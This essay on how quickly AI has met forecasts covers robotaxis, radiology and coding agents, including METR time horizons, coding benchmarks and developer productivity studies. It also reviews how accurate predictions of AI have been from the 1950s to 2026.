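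Waymo's robotaxi service reached 14 cities in September, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026), though Herger counted 13 metropolitan areas at the same time. Some had restricted access at first. On 14 October, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone could now hail a car in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. Later that month, the company was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

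California's safety figures also improved. Waymo reported 201 collisions in 33.3 million miles between July and September, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of data available. In the previous quarter it had reported 291 collisions over a shorter distance. The fall is good evidence that the cars are improving, but the rate can't be fairly compared with that of human crashes reported to the police, because the regulator counts any contact, however minor.

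Waymo's total distance passed 300 million miles in October, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026). The company has therefore only recently driven far enough for a comparison of deaths to mean much, and its software changed over those miles.

Waymo's driverless cars still need human help, with remote staff stepping in about four times per 100 rides in California. The company also stopped using freeways for more than two months, until the end of July.

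### Capability, reliability and adoption

A technology can be late because of a delay in capability, reliability or adoption. In a capability delay, it can't yet do the task even in good conditions. In a reliability delay, it usually succeeds but fails too often in unusual conditions. In an adoption delay, it works well enough, but rules, costs and habits hold back its use. Asking what would have happened without one of these obstacles helps identify which delay caused a missed deadline.

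Reliability explains most of the delay in driverless cars. By March 2018 Waymo already had cars on public roads with nobody in the front seat, so the basic capability existed. Even if every regulator had given permission that year, Waymo could not have shown that its cars would cope with rare events in a dozen new cities. Adoption is probably the bigger constraint now. California did not approve Waymo's expansion to Sacramento and San Diego until August 2026, and the business is expensive to build. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and other ventures, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

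The five-year deadline in radiology was missed mainly because the models were not capable enough. Each available model answered one narrow question, so hospitals could not have dismissed their radiologists in 2021 even without regulation. For tools that do match specialists, adoption is now a larger obstacle. Insurance and approval are problems, and more than a quarter of the doctors in a 2026 American Medical Association survey had received no training in AI. These delays do not explain why the number of radiologists rose. That part of the forecast would have been wrong even with a later deadline, because it misjudged the job.

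Hinton and the car companies were right about the direction of the technology but years too early. Driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in more than a dozen cities five years after Ford's deadline, and AI reads more scans every year. By comparison, investors in the neural networks of the late 1980s had to wait more than two decades. A shorter delay makes sense because the method already worked by 2016, and the remaining task was to extend it and make it dependable. But two well-known cases cannot establish a typical delay, and Zimmer's forecast about private cars still looks wrong by much more than a few years.

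Gans compares radiologists to the canary that miners used to detect gas. Their job seemed especially exposed to AI, so he argues that its survival should make us more confident about other jobs. This is reasonable for jobs with similar protections, but weaker for jobs without them. Radiologists need a licence, their mistakes can kill patients, and some of their work takes place in the room with the scanner. Driverless cars are expensive, need permission to use the road, and often have only a second or two to avoid a crash.

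Much office work has none of these protections. A program that drafts letters or translates manuals doesn't need a body, a licence or a road, and its supplier can offer it to every customer on the same day. People can often check the result before it does any harm, so an error rate that would be intolerable in a car may be acceptable. Such programs could therefore become reliable enough to use, and be widely adopted, much sooner, but we can't estimate how much sooner from the experience of hospitals and driverless cars.

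The effect on employment would still depend on how much demand for the work grows as it gets cheaper. In the 2026 interview Hinton said that demand for call centres is less elastic than demand for health care, and that AI will replace everyone who works in them. The interviewer replied that companies selling AI for customer service report longer calls with human staff, because the AI handles simple requests such as password resets and leaves people more time for difficult ones. This doesn't refute Hinton, since staff could be taking longer calls but far fewer of them. Hinton, however, gave no employment figures.

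## AI coding agents, 2021–2026

Programming is office work with few of the protections that slowed AI in hospitals and on the roads. GitHub's Copilot, the first AI program for writing code to reach a wide audience, appeared as a preview in 2021 and went on general release in June 2022. It suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) divides the coding agents that followed into two kinds. Synchronous agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, work alongside the programmer in real time, while asynchronous agents work on a task alone and return a finished change.

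### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools for reading files, editing them and running programs. Its developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing and code, which gives it a working knowledge of programming languages and of the subjects programs deal with, such as invoices. Then they use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, such as fixing a bug, and a computer checks each attempt, for example by running tests. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in the successful attempts more likely.

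Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result. A test can show whether a program adds up an invoice correctly, but it is much harder to test whether a colleague will understand the code next year.

Suppose a company asks an agent to cancel every order that stays unpaid for a week. The agent works in a loop:

1. It searches the company's code for the files that deal with orders and reads them.
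2. It writes a function that finds orders more than seven days old that customers have not fully paid for, and cancels them.
3. It runs the company's tests. One fails, because the function has cancelled an order whose customer had paid half.
4. The error message becomes part of the model's input. The agent changes the function to skip part-paid orders and runs the tests again.
5. When they pass, it submits a pull request, a proposed change that other programmers can review before they merge it into the shared code.

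The agent wrote new code to handle part-paid orders after a failed test revealed them. A CASE tool or no-code platform would have needed its designers to prepare for such orders.

The older tools were more predictable than agents, which might skip part-paid orders on one occasion and refund them on another. Without a test for part payments, the agent might not have detected the problem. Skipping those orders was a guess, because the company may prefer to cancel them and return the money.

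### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It times people on a collection of software and research tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 12 hours and b equal to 1, a model would complete 67% of six-hour tasks and 80% of three-hour tasks. The hours are a person's working time, and the agent may finish much sooner.

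| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | nearly 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Long tasks are scarce, and METR has often had to guess how long people would take to complete them. When METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 were eight hours or longer. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. This has little effect on the trend, because if horizons double every four months, a 20% cut delays the forecast by about six weeks.

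METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning caused much of the progress, since a computer can't easily check either kind of work.

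### Whether the work is good enough to use

Code can pass every test and still not be good enough for a careful programmer to merge. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built a benchmark to measure whether code meets that higher standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 open-source maintainers created tasks from their own code, spending over 40 hours on each, with criteria for whether they would accept a solution. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets, so a model's average of 50% does not mean that maintainers would merge half its changes.

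Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, uses larger tasks and stricter criteria than the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5 led the first results with 45.5%, and in November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The new version also showed a wider gap between Opus 5.5 and some weaker models. Kimi K3, for example, trailed it by nearly 28 points, up from about ten on the previous version.

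According to Cognition, models do very well with long, careful instructions but struggle to infer what a user intends, respect unstated constraints, and anticipate the long-term consequences of a change. For example, a user may report a bug in one part of a program when a parallel part has the same bug. The benchmark requires the agent to find and fix both.

Cognition has a commercial interest in the subject, but its standard does not seem designed to make agents look good. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, and reviewers often found subtle problems in the accepted changes. Some of the original programmers would presumably have lost marks too, so a score of 49.1% doesn't mean that an agent has half the ability of a professional.

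The Remote Labor Index tests agents on whole jobs, many of them outside programming. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), which introduced the test, Mazeika and colleagues gave agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose sixteenfold, but these projects begin after a client has decided what to ask for. The goal is also set in advance in O'Connell (2026), *MirrorCode*, a test from the research institute Epoch AI. Agents rebuild entire programs without seeing the source code, and the original program determines what the copy should do.

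Other tests leave more of the design to the agent. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Agents were given the code behind 48 computer science papers, with the part that implemented each paper's main idea deleted, and had five hours to write something better without internet access. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 papers and GPT-6 Astra on 22. Brooks would have counted devising a new method as part of the essential difficulty of software. The agents may have read some of the papers during training, but remembering the published code would not have been enough to beat it. However, they had a measurable goal, which researchers choosing a new project usually lack.

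### The trial that found a slowdown

Benchmarks do not measure whether programmers get more done. *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly chose the tasks on which the developers could use AI. Those tasks took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Yet the developers believed that AI was speeding them up, a discrepancy that *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) also stresses. Programmers' own estimates of how much time AI saves them therefore deserve little weight.

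METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why it went wrong. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were withholding some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

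A trial can miss most of a real gain if developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to nine hours each and the other five to two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. If the developer withholds four of the tasks that AI does quickly, the total in the trial falls from 60 hours to 47, a saving of 22%. If the developer withholds all five, the measured saving is only 10%.

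In the raw results, the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time and the new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger (METR, 2026). The 2025 slowdown remains a sound result about the tools of that spring, when the best models had time horizons of one or two hours, but it is poor evidence about agents in late 2026.

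In a later METR study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants used AI. They had eight hours to make a program for adapting AI models run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making it about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task and an easily measured goal, so the gain on ordinary work could be much smaller.

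AI companies are among the heaviest users of coding agents, and METR also spent 11 weeks examining their effect on research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

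### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured in merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. The average number of pull requests submitted by active developers slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

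The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues who were not using it. By this method, AI use multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so the data can't show how much of it was due to AI. Two stricter methods estimated smaller gains, one of which was not statistically significant.

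The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so programmers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet managers' targets for pull requests. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. The weaker result in older repositories fits METR's first trial, whose participants worked on mature projects.

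Programmers did not reverse a larger share of changes after merging them, so there was no sudden collapse in quality. But people reviewed only 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written review comments on 21%, down from 39%. Programmers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, and some problems take years to appear. The maintenance costs of XCON were not obvious in its first ten months either.

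The company's spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer per month, or about $10,000 a year. If a programmer costs $200,000 a year, a 5% gain would cover that. By most estimates, the company's gain was well above 5%, whereas many buyers of CASE tools got no gain. However, this was close to an ideal case because the company set no limit on AI spending and had many new projects.

### Much more code, somewhat more software

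Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows how much each measure rose with autocomplete and both kinds of agent.

| Measure | Level compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
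| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The ratio of 2.8 for commits is the widely reported 180% gain, and the ratio of 1.3 for releases is a 30% gain. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the release figure leaves out any contribution from asynchronous agents, because they cannot release software themselves. People who use these agents may still release more, so the true effect could be larger.

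The researchers explain the decline down the table by how poorly code substitutes for the human work that follows it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights is

output = (½a^−3 + ½h^−3)^(−1/3),

where a is the amount of code, h is the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. However much code the agents write, output can't rise by more than 26% while h stays at 1.

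This is a tighter limit than Brooks's formula gives for a tool that eliminates half the work, because Brooks assumed that people would spend the saved time on the rest of the job. If programmers who write less code review more of it, h rises as well, and doubling both doubles the output. The 30% gain in releases may therefore partly reflect how companies organised their work in those years, and they can change some of that without better AI.

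*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar bottleneck in data from 718 firms. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Gains in coding productivity only partly carried through to the firms' software output or employment.

If each programmer ships 30% more and customers want no more software than before, companies need 23% fewer programmers. App store data give some reason to worry that demand won't keep up. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications since mid-2025 in three of four large marketplaces, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. However, much commercial software never reaches an app store because companies build it for themselves, and the unmet demand of the 1980s was for this kind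 of software.

### Two forecasts with dates

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in a year. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which sells coding agents, but his forecast was specific enough to check. The first deadline passed in September 2025 and the second in March 2026.

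The claim was wrong about code in general. METR noted in February 2026 that Claude Code wrote about 4% of commits on GitHub, a figure that excludes other tools and unlabelled work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for traces of any AI tool in 2,135 public repositories belonging to AI developers and other large organisations, and found them in 17% of pull requests by the end of its study period. The real share must be higher, because programmers can use AI without leaving a trace, but these organisations should also use AI more than most.

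The share of pull requests labelled as AI-authored reached about 90% in April 2026 at the company that He and colleagues studied. Amodei's forecast was therefore at least seven months too early, even for an enthusiastic company with an unlimited budget. The company's output had doubled, far short of the tenfold gain one might expect if AI did 90% of the work. Amodei had allowed for this in the same talk, saying that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and make the main design decisions until AI eventually took over those tasks too.

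Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made the opposite mistake. In January 2026 she forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By early March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought this much too conservative. In this period, capability grew faster than an expert like Cotra expected, while use grew more slowly than a seller like Amodei had forecast.

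### The recurring dream

In *Why We've Tried to Replace Developers Every Decade Since 1969*, the consultant Stephan Schwab (2025) argues that the hope of replacing programmers with AI repeats a mistake people made with COBOL, CASE tools, Visual Basic and no-code platforms. Each made some programming easier, but demand for programmers kept growing. Schwab thinks this is because typing and syntax were never the main constraint. A program that takes an order, checks the stock, charges the customer and sends an email sounds simple, but somebody has to work out what happens if another order has reserved the stock, the customer pays only part of the price, or the email service is down. Schwab considers this thinking the real work of software development, and concludes that AI will change the job without replacing programmers.

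Evidence from 2026 partly supports Schwab. Agents perform worst when the request is incomplete, and Cognition's list of their failings closely resembles what Rich and Waters said in 1988 about brief requirements.

But many of Schwab's questions have standard answers. A competent programmer would make the program try again when the email service is down and ensure that it never charges a customer twice. Agents can often supply such answers because the same problems occur in many programs in their training data. They can't tell from the code whether this company would rather keep a part-paid order open or refund it. An agent can ask, but someone at the company has to decide, which may take a minute, whereas writing and testing the code for that decision might once have taken a day.

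Schwab's long history of failed tools is also much weaker evidence about agents than it looks, because those tools covered only what their designers had foreseen, and agents can often go further. Schwab gives no date by which AI should have replaced programmers if he is wrong, so nothing that happens in the next few years could clearly refute him.

How much agents speed up a software project depends on how much of the work besides coding they do. Brooks's 1975 schedule allotted a third of the time to planning, a sixth to coding and half to testing. Agents write code, but they also run tests, trace failures and fix them. If they made coding and testing five times as fast, the whole project would go 1 / (1/3 + (2/3)/5) = 2.1 times as fast. If coding and testing took no time at all, it would go three times as fast. For a tenfold gain, agents would also have to cut planning time by 70%.

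The first of these results is close to the doubling that He and colleagues observed, but the match is weak evidence because Brooks's shares are half a century old and a merged pull request is only part of a project.

Agents already do part of the planning. They can explain an unfamiliar program, propose a design, and build the quick prototypes that Brooks recommended. They can also invent a better method when success is easy to measure, as the Berkeley test shows. They are still bad at choosing a worthwhile goal when nobody has specified one.

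## How accurate forecasts of AI have been

Amodei and Cotra named dates, so anyone can check their forecasts. Researchers have made forecasts about AI since the 1950s, but the early ones are harder to score because many named no date and later writers often quote them out of context.

### What the founders said

Herbert Simon told an audience in 1957 that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He said that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does, but gave no date. In the same talk he made some ten-year forecasts, including that a computer would be world chess champion. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997, forty years later.

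In 1960, Simon made his best-known forecast, that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser read it in context and doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep jobs such as driving earth-moving machines and serving customers face to face. But Simon was applying comparative advantage, by which people keep the work where machines' lead is smallest, even if machines are better at everything. His forecast of what machines could do by 1980 was badly wrong, though his view of which jobs people would keep has lasted much better.

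The mathematician I. J. Good was unusual in giving margins of error with his forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he expected machines to be solving the hardest problems in science by 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the date he had given in 1962.

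Minsky said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his and his readers' lifetimes. He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote, more confidently, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Life magazine published a more extreme forecast in 1970, which people still quote. The journalist Brad Darrach reported Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky vehemently denied it at the time, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation "made up".

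Minsky had a reputation to protect, so his denial is not decisive, but Darrach was an unreliable reporter. His article was about Shakey, the robot that Charles Rosen's group turned to after working on perceptrons. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that Darrach never saw it run, though he described watching it go from office to office. A deadline of 1978 also fits poorly with the "generation" Minsky had allowed three years earlier. The quotation shouldn't count as a forecast by Minsky.

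### What other researchers expected

The earliest known survey suggests that Simon and Minsky were more optimistic than most of their colleagues, at least by 1972. Donald Michie reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Asked when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years. No machine met that standard by 2022, so the largest group was right.

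The survey shows that not everyone in the field was euphoric, but more than half of the respondents still predicted dates that were too early. It was also conducted after the ALPAC report and after the perceptron groups had given up, and some of the same people may have been more hopeful in 1960.

Some prominent scientists had doubts even then. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, who later chaired ALPAC, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that research on neural networks had "a long-range future". He did not expect spectacular results within a decade or two without a breakthrough in the study of the brain. That was a very good forecast of the next twenty years, though Shannon also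 expected remarkable advances from symbolic methods over the same period.

Muehlhauser tried to work out whether he would have believed the optimists at the time. He thinks he might well have if he had read for fewer than 15 hours and talked with a few of them. With more than 40 hours, he thinks his view would probably have been closer to Shannon's and Pierce's. He admits that he can't set aside what he knows about the following fifty years, and he describes his study as incomplete and unsystematic. The published forecasts he used are also a narrow sample. Of the 65 made by individuals, 46 came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

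### Dreyfus as a forecaster

The most substantial early critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965. He argued that people grasp what matters in a situation without working through explicit rules, so programs made of such rules would stall after their first successes. Muehlhauser expected a poor argument but concluded that Dreyfus had been largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers rarely replied to Dreyfus, and often misrepresented him when they did.

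Expert systems in the 1980s were brittle, much as Dreyfus's argument would lead one to expect. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when other passages make clear that he meant one programmed with explicit rules. Digital computers now translate languages, recognise faces and hold conversations, using networks that learned from examples. An investor who took Dreyfus literally would have avoided the losses of the 1980s but also missed the gains after 2012.

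A forecast can get the timing right even if the argument behind it is bad. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube attacked AI, partly on the ground that Gödel's theorem rules out machine intelligence. Gödel had proved that consistent formal systems rich enough for arithmetic leave some truths unprovable, but Taube never explained why this would not rule out human intelligence too. His doubts about the near future were correct, but his argument would have given him no reason to change his mind when the methods changed. Dreyfus objected to a particular method, so a reader could at least check whether new programs still used it.

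### Always twenty years away

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always about twenty years away. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this on 95 predictions made since 1950, reducing each to a single predicted year. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. They rejected this idea because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

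A third of the answers in one ten-year window is a noticeable cluster, but two thirds of the forecasters said something else. The paper's other finding, that experts were no different from non-experts, rested on a mistake. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains, the column used to identify experts actually recorded how each prediction was made. Several people, including Good, appeared in both groups, and one of the entries under "expert authority" was Brad Darrach's. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's occupation:

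| Forecaster | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Occupation seems to matter, though each group is small. People who worked on general AI were much more hopeful than other AI researchers, either because they knew more or because hopeful people choose that work.

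AI Impacts (2015), a research project that cleaned up the same data, found almost no correlation (0.13) between the year of a prediction and how far ahead it placed AI. That fits the joke, although most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which left little time for the distance to shrink. The six earliest predictions all placed AI less than the median of 30 years away. If each were equally likely to fall above or below the median, this would happen one time in 64.

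Armstrong and Sotala also argued that forecasts are likely to be poor because people can estimate how long hard work will take, but not when somebody will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century problem about prime numbers. They took its age as a sign that a solution was probably not close. A proof produced with AI settled it fourteen years later, in November 2026.

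### Mathematics benchmarks

Since about 2021, many forecasts of AI's abilities have been too cautious. When MATH, a set of problems from American high-school mathematics contests, came out in January 2021, the best model scored about 7%. That summer Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. According to Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters expected a score of about 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, they expected 57% and the best model scored 68%.

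Steinhardt's forecast for MATH had been even lower. He did much better the next year, when the results for MATH and MMLU fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecast distributions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) ranks him and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus as the best calibrated in the experiment and the Hypermind superforecasters as the furthest off.

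The first mistake would have been hard to avoid by following the trend. The researchers who built the MATH benchmark had looked at how scores rose with model size, found that they rose very slowly, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms.

The 169 superforecasters and specialists in a larger 2022 tournament showed the same bias. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions with known answers. An AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a probability of 2.3%, and specialists 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

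Although these forecasters underestimated AI progress, their median forecasts for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 were at least 30 times too high. Despite their mistakes on AI, superforecasters were about as accurate as the other group across all 38 questions. Neither group's individual members beat a rule that simply extended the current trend.

### Surveys of researchers

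Larger surveys have asked AI researchers about the whole field. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a 2016 survey that defined human-level AI as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Previous surveys often used an easier standard, so their predicted dates should be earlier and are not directly comparable.

A 2016 survey asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. When the survey asked instead about machines taking over every occupation, the median answer was 2138. Alexander points out in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the two questions mean nearly the same thing. The 77-year gap suggests that many respondents were making up an answer on the spot.

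The 352 researchers did better on 32 specific milestones. By Alexander's scoring in 2023, which he admits is subjective, six milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast and six were late. Language and programming progressed faster than expected, and games and robotics more slowly. AI wrote passable high-school history essays in 2023, the year the researchers had forecast, but still couldn't beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds, which they had expected by 2020. DeepMind's AlphaGo had already beaten a Go champion, Lee Sedol, in 2016, so the researchers estimated when a program could do it after training on only about 50,000 games, as many as a human champion plays. They said 2024, and another group of researchers, asked six years after them, said 2032.

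That second group, surveyed in the summer of 2022, looks much worse. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the researchers had forecast and none arrived late. This count exaggerates their bias, because Alexander scored the forecasts in 2023 and all the median dates were 2024 or later, so no milestone could have been late yet. The size of the errors is more damaging. Eight of the nine milestones arrived outside the researchers' 90% confidence intervals. They forecast that AI would win at top-level poker in 2027, when it had done so in 2019. ChatGPT met five of the milestones about three months after the survey, though the researchers had forecast that those would take four to ten years.

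Alexander's explanation resembles the joke about twenty years. People may choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem and give the same number whenever someone asks. Between the two surveys, the typical milestone date moved three years later. It would have moved six years later if respondents had only repeated the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to their original dates.

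Surveys have asked AI researchers when there will be a 50% chance that machines can outperform humans at every task. The combined forecast barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, but fell to 2047 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). A 13-year revision in a single year suggests that the earlier dates had little basis. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) had found signs of movement on narrower questions, with researchers surveyed in 2019 giving earlier dates than those surveyed in 2016 for 13 of 18 milestones.

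The earlier forecasts for mathematics now look far too late. The 2016 group expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066, and the 2022 group expected this in 2037. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came forty years before the first date and eleven years before the second.

### Test scores and everything else

Forecasters have often made different mistakes about benchmark scores than about the rest of the world. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus. Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023 in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. The crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, leaving no overall bias. Prieto doubts that some of the non-benchmark questions had much to do with AI progress, since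 one measure of computing power covered supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

By 2025, benchmark forecasts had improved. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media, forecast the state of AI at the end of that year.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
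| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were unusual in that half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, yet they still underestimated revenue by nearly half. An out-of-date starting figure explains part of the error, but Epoch AI calculates that a correct one, combined with the fastest growth most of them assumed, would have given a forecast of only $19 billion. The forecasters' 80% confidence intervals for revenue contained the actual figure 58% of the time.

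Enthusiasts have also predicted faster progress than occurred. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described AI automating its own research within a few years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment published by the AI Futures Project, estimates that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, a step expected to take a year would take about eighteen months.

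### Forecasts for 2026

Nobody can fully score forecasts for 2026 until the year ends, including those in the survey launched with the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, but some partial results are available. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra reviewed ten of her January forecasts five months early. She had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. Over the summer she decided that this was clearly wrong, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous.

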